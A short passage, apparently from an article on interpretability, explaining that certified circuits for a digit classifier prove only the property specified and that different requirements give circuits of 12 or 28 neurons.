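A proof also establishes only the property the researchers specified, which may not be the one they care about. For the digits, Hadad and colleagues required the circuit's score for the correct digit to stay within 2 logits of the network's. That difference can change the odds between two digits by a factor of 7.4, and the requirement doesn't limit the other nine scores, so a certified circuit can still predict a different digit from the network.

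The researchers tried other requirements on the same network. When the correct digit only had to keep half its original lead over the runner-up, the certified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons. When all ten scores had to stay within 4 logits, they averaged 28.1. All these circuits have valid proofs, so we cannot use the proofs to decide whether an explanation of the network's behaviour should include 12 neurons or 28.
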